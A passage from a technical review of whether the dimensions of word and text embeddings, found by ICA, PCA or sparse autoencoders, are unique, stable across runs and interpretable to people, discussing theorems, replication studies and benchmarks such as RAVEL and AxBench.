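Users can check some of these assumptions. If all the factors were Gaussian, the vectors' coordinates along any axis would be Gaussian too. Yamagiwa and colleagues found heavy tails, which rules this out. Louis Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, checked by plotting pairs of factors and looking for streaks of points running out from the centre. Rohe and Zeng report that he thought a plot with evenly scattered points "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

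The independence assumption holds less well, because Oyama and colleagues found that axes for related topics, such as food and drink, stay dependent. ICA can probably still separate them, but the proofs no longer guarantee it. The vectors alone can't confirm linear mixing, because the impossibility theorem gives a nonlinear alternative for any independent factors with densities. Both proofs therefore show only that the factors are fixed if the vectors arose in a certain way, and someone has to use evidence beyond the vectors to judge whether they did.

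### A uniqueness theorem for sparse features

Comon's result requires at least as many dimensions as factors, so it can't justify the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have a theorem for that case. Their starting point is a postulate about the vector $f(x)$ of a text $x$:

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,a_1+z_2(x)\,a_2+\dots+z_M(x)\,a_M$$

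Each feature $i$ has a direction $a_i$ and a nonnegative strength $z_i(x)$. There can be far more features than dimensions, but at most $K$ of them are active in any one text. The directions must differ enough that different combinations of $K$ features never give the same vector.

The theorem also assumes that any $K$ features can occur together, in many different proportions. Then no other set of features can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active at a time. A set with fewer features in total needs at least $2K$ active features for some texts, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the original set in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the original features atomic. They proved restricted versions of their theorems by hand and the final versions with the help of AI, and verified the results with the proof checker Lean.

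Different proportions matter because a sparse method can merge separate factors into single features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, with two active for each object. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active for each object, so a sparse method would use the nine instead.

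Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out the nine combined features only if the strengths of colour and shape vary. A single "blue square" direction can't rebuild both a vector with a lot of "blue" and a little "square" and a vector with the reverse. If colour and shape are either present or absent, the nine features fit perfectly and the theorem doesn't apply. Whether sparsity fixes the factors therefore depends on whether concepts vary in strength.

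A fixed vocabulary can't fully meet the condition either (unless $K$ is 1), because a finite list of words contains each set of features in only a finite number of proportions. For example, the vocabulary can be fitted by the embedding with one dimension per word that Subramanian and colleagues warned about, which rebuilds every vector with a single active feature. The theorem suits texts better than words, because texts can vary without limit.

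### Testing the theory

Nobody knows the number of atomic features, $M$, and any SAE that people can train probably has fewer. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for these smaller SAEs. If an SAE with $m$ features allows the right number to be active and is close to the lowest possible error, it recovers the most common atomic features, those whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. The theorem also assumes that no two features always occur together, since no method could separate them.

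This guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the hundredth most common feature is 10,000 times rarer than the first, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of $m$. Making the SAE four times as large would only double that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

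If the theory is right, the common features in a small SAE should also appear in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the embeddings of 90 million texts and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

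Peng and colleagues compared the features of a 4,096-feature SAE with those of five larger SAEs. When they matched features by direction, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five. Matching features by when they were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These results are strong evidence that size alone doesn't determine what an SAE finds. But the features that persisted, about 3,000 for Gemini when matched by direction, equal only 2.3% of the number in the largest SAE.

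The second prediction was tested by training SAEs with 16,384 features on the full collection and on four selections from it, such as the datasets built from Wikipedia and those that were not. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on which two SAEs were compared. Principal components matched much less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so the similarity of the texts can't explain all of the overlap between features. Still, in many cases changing the training data replaced more than half of the features.

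### When a feature splits

Leask and colleagues studied feature splitting, the tendency of larger SAEs to replace a broad feature with narrower ones. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased the error because they repeated information it already had, so they could only be used to replace existing features.

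Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". They conclude that a larger SAE is unlikely to find one correct list of features, and that users should choose the size that suits their task.

Peng and colleagues think splitting disappears once SAEs are large enough. Their example is a feature for the initial letter "a". The table shows what share of the "ab" and "ap" examples activated this broad feature in Gemini SAEs of three sizes.

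| Features in the SAE | "ab" examples | "ap" examples |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate features for "ab" and "ap" cover most of the broad feature's former examples. In the largest, the broad and narrow features both appear. If this happens generally, a broad concept such as "animal" could disappear from an SAE of one size and return in a larger one.

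The larger SAEs in this experiment also had more active features, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs the same number, the broad feature no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features. But the right number is the unknown $K$ of the theory, and raising it has a drawback when people compare runs.

### Repeating the run

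Some instability arises in training, before anyone looks for factors. Zobnin's argument that two training runs differ by a rotation assumed that they give nearly the same cosines. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) describes work by Hellrich and Hahn in which words' nearest neighbours changed substantially when only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, was different. Rotation preserves cosines, so it cannot fully align such runs.

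ICA can produce different components each time it is run on the same word vectors. Li and colleagues ran it ten times on the 300-dimensional fastText vectors of each language and grouped the components into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by how similar its members were to each other, minus their similarity to all other components. Only 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese scored above 0.8, below which quality dropped sharply. The comparison between languages used 118 components from each, so nearly half of the Japanese ones were below that level, which may be one reason so few had counterparts.

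Some of the unstable components may be noise, as Musil and Mareček suspected of some of theirs. If the noise is close to Gaussian, those components can rotate into one another, and each run will produce a different set.

The strongest components are more reliable. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* compared eight ICA runs on text embeddings and found that the components that stood out correlated strongly from run to run. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) found more than 100 ICA axes with a common meaning across five embedding models, including BERT and GPT-2, but no such PCA axes. ICA therefore seems to find some axes that are reproducible, perhaps a third, and many that depend on the run.

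SAEs show a similar mixture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the internal vectors of language models, using the same data in the same order but different random starts. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of their 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

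These figures look much worse than Peng and colleagues' 70%, but the tests differ. Paulo and Belrose required a match in both the encoder and the decoder, while the 70% depends only on the decoder's directions. Peng and colleagues started from a small SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs share more of their features. The vectors also came from different kinds of models. Both sets of results are compatible with the recovery principle, under which only common features are guaranteed to be stable. In Paulo and Belrose's test, the most frequently active features appeared in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, although some fairly frequent ones didn't recur either.

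Two later studies measured how stability depends on the number of active features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the smaller Pythia-70m and counted a feature as stable only if it had a match in all three runs. The table gives the percentage of stable features.

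| Active features | GPT-2 | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.9 | |
| 48 | 56.0 | |
| 64 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| 80 | 49.9 | |
| 128 | | 55.7 |
| 256 | | 3.4 |

Allowing more active features makes an SAE more faithful and may prevent splitting, but it also makes the features less stable. The collapse at 256 active features comes partly from features that were almost never active, though only about 16% of the others were stable. Peng and colleagues' theory can cover at most 256 active features in Pythia-70m. It requires any $2K$ feature directions to be linearly independent, where $K$ is the number of active features, and the model's vectors have 512 dimensions.

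Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of the features were stable in an SAE with the older penalty on absolute values, and almost none failed to recur. But this SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with a similar number of active features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8% of the top-k features still recurred in almost none of the other runs.

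All three studies gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the features easier to match, so the features would probably agree less if an SAE were retrained on new text.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one run lie in nearly the same subspace as those from another, but along different axes. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the rotation problem confined to a small part of the space. These results suggest that reporting a group of dimensions, as Liao and colleagues do for labelled attributes, may sometimes be safer than interpreting each axis.

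Users may be able to find the stable features without dozens of runs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six properties of a single SAE, and their prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours recurred more often across runs, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

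### What a stable factor shows

A factor that returns in every run doesn't depend on a particular random start. If it also returns with different training texts, it is probably not specific to one collection. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features also matter more to the vectors, since removing them damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

They also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure that testing the descriptions would have missed. Readable features can also be unstable in a trained model. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the closest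 feature in the second SAE was largely unrelated.

A stable dimension may also be hard to interpret. PCA has no random start and returns the same axes every time it runs on the same vectors, but Musil and Mareček found those axes no more interpretable than the raw dimensions. Repeating a method shows whether its results depend on chance, but it doesn't test the method's assumptions, because every run makes the same ones.

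Stable structure can also come from word frequency and spelling rather than meaning, since both leave regular traces in the vectors that a method may find in every run. Even among meaningful factors, the stable ones may not be those a person would choose. Matthey and colleagues give the example of colour, which people usually describe by hue and saturation, although amounts of red, green and blue describe it just as completely. If a method finds red, green and blue in every run, its dimensions are stable, but none of them corresponds to hue.

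## Whether people understand the factors and get the concepts they want

A factor that appears in every run is of little use to people who can't tell what it means or who wanted a different concept. Most of the evidence that people understand the dimensions comes from word intrusion tests, whose scores include lucky guesses.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose that judges always find the intruder on a coherent dimension and pick one of the five words at random on any other. If a share $p$ of the dimensions is coherent, the expected score is $p+0.2(1-p)$, which gives

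$$p=\frac{\text{score}-0.2}{0.8}$$

| Dimensions tested | Score | Coherent after correction |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, in the ICA study | 31% | 14% |
| ICA | 42% | 27% |
| GloVe, in the SPINE study | 23% | 4% |
| SPINE from GloVe | 68% | 60% |
| word2vec, in the SPINE study | 26% | 8% |
| SPINE from word2vec | 75% | 69% |

The two studies differ in too many ways to rank the methods by comparing SPINE's 60% with ICA's 27%. Musil and Mareček tested both ends of each of the 512 ICA components, and 27% of the ends, or about 276, were coherent. If no component has two coherent ends, 54% of the components have one, which is close to SPINE's 60%.

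Musil and Mareček also averaged their three judges' answers, while Subramanian and colleagues took a majority vote, which raises any score above the level of guessing. If each judge independently found the intruder 60% of the time on every question, the vote would be right 72% of the time. ICA's intruders only had to rank high on another component, while SPINE's also had to come from the bottom half of the dimension being tested, so an ICA intruder may occasionally have fitted the group.

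SPINE covered only 15,000 frequent words, which most judges would know. The two studies also used different judges and vectors trained on different texts. Even the raw word2vec dimensions scored 31% in one study and 26% in the other. A fair ranking would require applying both methods to the same vectors and using the same questions and judges.

The correction is rough because it assumes that every ICA direction is either perfectly clear or completely unclear. If that were true, all three judges would have agreed on the intruder in about 28% of the questions and on the same wrong word in about 2%, but the actual figures were 19% and 8%. Many directions must therefore be only partly clear, and some seem to have a pattern that draws judges to the wrong word. The 27% is better understood as an average degree of coherence than as a count of readable directions.

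### A coherence score that no rotation can raise

Zobnin's measure of coherence seems to contradict the ICA results, because its total is the same for every rotation. Write $W_i$ for the vector of word $i$, scaled to length one, and $W_{ik}$ for its value on dimension $k$. The score of dimension $k$ is

$$\text{interp}_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

To get the total, add up the scores of all the dimensions. For any pair of words, the products $W_{ik}W_{jk}$ add up to the dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$, so

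$$\sum_k \text{interp}_k=\sum_{i,j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The right-hand side contains only the cosines between words, which a rotation does not change, so the total stays the same. Zobnin proves this with matrices, using the fact that a rotation does not change a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation can still raise the scores of some dimensions while lowering others, and the first principal axis has the highest score a single dimension can reach.

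In the four-word example, each word has a cosine of 1 with itself, which contributes 4 to the total. "Elephant" and "bicycle" have a cosine of −1, as do "mouse" and "truck", and each pair counts in both orders, which adds another 4 and brings the total to 8. The dimensions for "animal" and "size" score 4 each, but so do the two meaningless dimensions after the rotation.

The same thing happens with the whitened vectors that ICA starts from. If they keep their lengths, every axis of every rotation gets exactly the same score, because Zobnin's measure depends only on variances and correlations, which rotation doesn't change after whitening. The measure therefore can't detect what ICA improves.

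Yamagiwa and colleagues raised the intruder distance ratio from 1.04 to 1.57 by rotation alone. This was possible because their ratio uses only the top five words of each dimension, whereas Zobnin's total uses every pair of words in the vocabulary. ICA turns an axis until a small group of words lies far out on it, so the words at the end belong together. This helps someone who reads the top words, but it doesn't show that the axis follows the concept among the thousands of words nearer the middle.

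### What the top examples hide

Top examples can also mislead a reader about the words or sentences that do have high values. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) put 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values on a dimension. For dimension 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people pulling things out of pockets and bags.

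Someone who had used only one collection would have given the dimension a clear but wrong name. This problem was common, since the dimensions had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in the space. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from BERT's own dimensions, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A pattern in a BERT dimension's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the dimension is special.

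They attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in the space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from a single cluster, which differs between collections. Some directions did follow the same property across a whole collection. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a dimension in 27% of cases for novels and 23% for one of the two Wikipedia collections, but in only 7% of cases for both.

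Only part of this applies to word vectors. The raw dimensions of GloVe score close to guessing, so an arbitrary axis usually has no readable group of words at its end, and this can't explain the high scores of SPINE and ICA. The dependence on the collection is more of a concern, because the top words of a SPINE dimension come from a list of 15,000 frequent words, and a larger vocabulary could put a different group ahead of them.

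Using more varied text helps. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the top examples for each dimension came from at least two of the many smaller datasets that make up the Pile. But the paper studied only dimensions that predict one particular next word, and these are more likely than others to behave consistently.

A feature's top examples also don't show what it does in a language model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features that make a coherent group of words more likely to come next, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though that share depends on cut-offs set at the median of one layer. Switching off a passing feature nearly always changed the score of its main word more than switching off a comparable failing feature did.

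Other features may affect which earlier words the model attends to, and a list of top examples would not reveal that. Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates another kind of illusion, which can arise when researchers change a model's internal vectors along a chosen subspace.

### Features that are random by design

A good score means more if a method with nothing to discover scores badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A Llama model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated that feature.

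Trained and random weights gave similar scores in the larger models, but trained weights scored higher in the smallest ones. The test could still be used to detect a complete lack of structure, because scores fell nearly to the level of guessing when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

Features from the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A feature for a single word is easy to describe correctly, so it scores well even though it shows nothing that the model has learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and that a random network preserves this sparsity. Like the single-word features, the embedding with one dimension per word is readable but uninformative.

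Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

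The soft-frozen version came close to a fully trained autoencoder on every test. Its descriptions correctly predicted whether a feature was active in 88% of cases, compared with 90% for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is right about the tests, but the soft-frozen features are less random than they sound. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that started at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for the trained autoencoder and 79% for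 the soft-frozen one.

Even strict freezing made almost no difference on one test. Korznikov and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the single feature that best detected a concept, such as a sentiment or a programming language. At one level of sparsity, the trained autoencoder and the one with random directions both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, enough that a few will match almost any concept by chance.

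Comparing SPINE with an autoencoder that has frozen random directions would show how much of SPINE's 68% comes from what it learned and how much from sparsity alone.

### People and language models as judges

Most of the recent scores come from language models, so they indicate what people understand only if models and people agree. Musil and Mareček's totals are encouraging, because people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all put ICA well ahead of the raw dimensions, but the share of directions judged coherent is higher with GPT-3.5 than with people. GPT-3.5 passed 46% of the ICA tests, and random guessing would pass about 6% under the stricter rule for the machine test. Correcting for guessing as before makes 42% of the ICA directions coherent, compared with 27% for human judges. For the raw dimensions, the figures are 24% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for people.

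The machine test drew its words from the top 20 instead of the top four, so the difference in results may not be due only to the judges. Knowledge may also matter, because a language model can recognise a group of names that an ordinary reader has never heard of. Such a dimension is coherent to the model but meaningless to the reader. Similar totals also don't show that people and models find the same dimensions clear. Musil and Mareček recommend the automated test but say that more work is needed to establish when it is reliable.

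Evidence from a related task is limited. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had Danish undergraduates rate texts that GPT-4o mini had also rated, for example on whether a given concept appeared in them. The students gave higher scores than the model on some of the ratings. The trial was small and gave no clear sign that GPT-4o mini was biased towards one method over another. Jørgensen and Hansen also found texts that the model had scored zero for a concept, although they were on the right topic or a closely related one.

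Human judges are also an imperfect standard. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets of sentences, and they disagreed about another 38%.

### When the factor is not the one a person wanted

A dimension can be understandable without being useful. The ICA component for the surnames of famous people called David can be named exactly, and a judge who knew the people could easily spot a word that didn't belong, but hardly anyone would have asked for this component. Musil and Mareček don't consider their components semantic primitives, the basic meanings from which some linguists think all others are built. They value components like this one for showing how the vectors, and therefore the news articles used to train them, organise information.

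Testing whether a method gives people the concepts they want requires a list of those concepts. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They took internal vectors from the language model Llama 2 7B and tested whether a method could find the part of a vector that holds only one attribute.

Suppose a method identifies part of a word's vector as representing "continent". To test this, researchers copy that part from the vector for Tokyo into the vector for Paris and have the model complete prompts about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of two percentages: how often the target attribute changes as it should and how often the other attributes stay the same.

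| Method | Labels used to fit it | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | correct answers after the swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS (distributed alignment search) looks for a small subspace that produces the right answer when copied. The multi-task version also trains the subspace so that copying it doesn't change the other attributes.

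The table overstates how well the methods without labels perform. PCA and the autoencoder were fitted without labels, but Huang and colleagues then used attribute labels to choose which dimensions to copy. Even so, neither method did better than changing nothing, which would score about 50 because it would never alter the target attribute but would nearly always preserve everything else.

Even with labels, all five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude. When attributes are this closely tied in the model, labelling them may not be enough to separate them.

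Newer autoencoders score much higher. In Korznikov and colleagues' version of the test, which uses Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 when enough features could be active, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the test again used labelled examples to choose which features to copy. With features chosen this way, an autoencoder with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, so part of the higher score comes from choosing well among many features. The models and procedures differ too much to compare 0.74 directly with the 65.6 for multi-task DAS.

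### Simple baselines with a few labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods more broadly, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, some written by GPT-4o mini and the rest ordinary answers from the Gemma model. Each method had to detect the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in another sense. It also had to steer the model, which means making it include the concept in its answers while still addressing the question and staying fluent.

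The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Use of labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | to compute a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | to fit a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |
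| SAE, feature chosen with labels | to choose a feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | to fit a classifier | 0.914 | |
| SAE, feature with the right description | none | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The best detector, which was also one of the simplest, takes the difference between the average vector of examples with the concept and the average vector of examples without it. This is the same method as drawing an axis from "mouse" to "elephant", but with many examples at each end instead of one word. For someone who can name a concept and collect a few dozen examples, it works better than searching through an autoencoder's features.

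The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder features. This should have given the autoencoder an advantage, but it was also a disadvantage in one way, because language models wrote the descriptions and many concern particular words instead of broader ideas. Choosing features by labels instead of descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature usually existed, but its published description didn't lead to it. Counting words did almost as well, so the detection test may not require much understanding of meaning.

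Later work has closed some of the gap. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides a model's space into regions around example vectors without using labels, then uses AxBench's labelled examples to pick one region per concept. On one layer of the smaller model, it scored 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the autoencoder feature chosen with labels and 0.946 for the difference of averages.

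Jørgensen and Hansen improved the steering results. They named autoencoder features by matching them with tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' study. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Asking the model to mention the concept still worked better than steering with the features.

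Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag on each forum, so this result shows only that some features match human concepts well. Someone who wants a particular concept may not find it among them. *MAxBench* (2026) likewise notes that a single feature may not match a target concept, and tries combining several.

The supervised methods have also improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with the score of about 0.64 that Wu and colleagues measured in 2025. A different way of choosing the training settings may explain much of the increase, but a method that only matches the 2025 score no longer matches a well-tuned LoRA.

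### Concepts that nobody listed

Supporters of unsupervised methods can reply that RAVEL and AxBench test the wrong thing. Both start from a list of concepts, so neither can measure whether a method finds concepts missing from that list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods work only for concepts known in advance, and say that supervised and unsupervised methods can complement each other.

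Good examples of such discoveries include the feature for "hope" in Tulu 3's training data and the one for astronomy papers that refute theories. Whether a random autoencoder could have produced the same feature matters less for discovery, because people can check what they find directly, as Jiang and colleagues did by testing Tulu 3.

The examples show that an autoencoder can make discoveries, but not how many features it misses. Korznikov and colleagues measured this on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of them and three other types recovered between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but they found almost only the most common features.

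This fits Peng and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees recovery only for common features. It also weakens the case for using autoencoders to discover concepts, because the rare concepts they tend to miss are also the ones people are more likely to leave off a list. Korznikov and colleagues think the task was easier than it is with real text because the artificial features were independent of one another.

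After features are discovered, someone still has to separate useful ones, like the one for "hope", from those like the surnames of people called David, and none of the scores described here distinguishes them. Once a feature looks useful, a few dozen labelled examples would be enough to compute a difference of averages, which would probably follow the concept more closely than the original feature does.

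One model can also combine the two approaches. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for images. It removes some of an autoencoder's features and adds new ones for user-named concepts that the remaining features don't cover. Another model, CLIP, supplies the labels for the added concepts, so nobody has to label images by hand, but a person still has to know which concepts to ask for.
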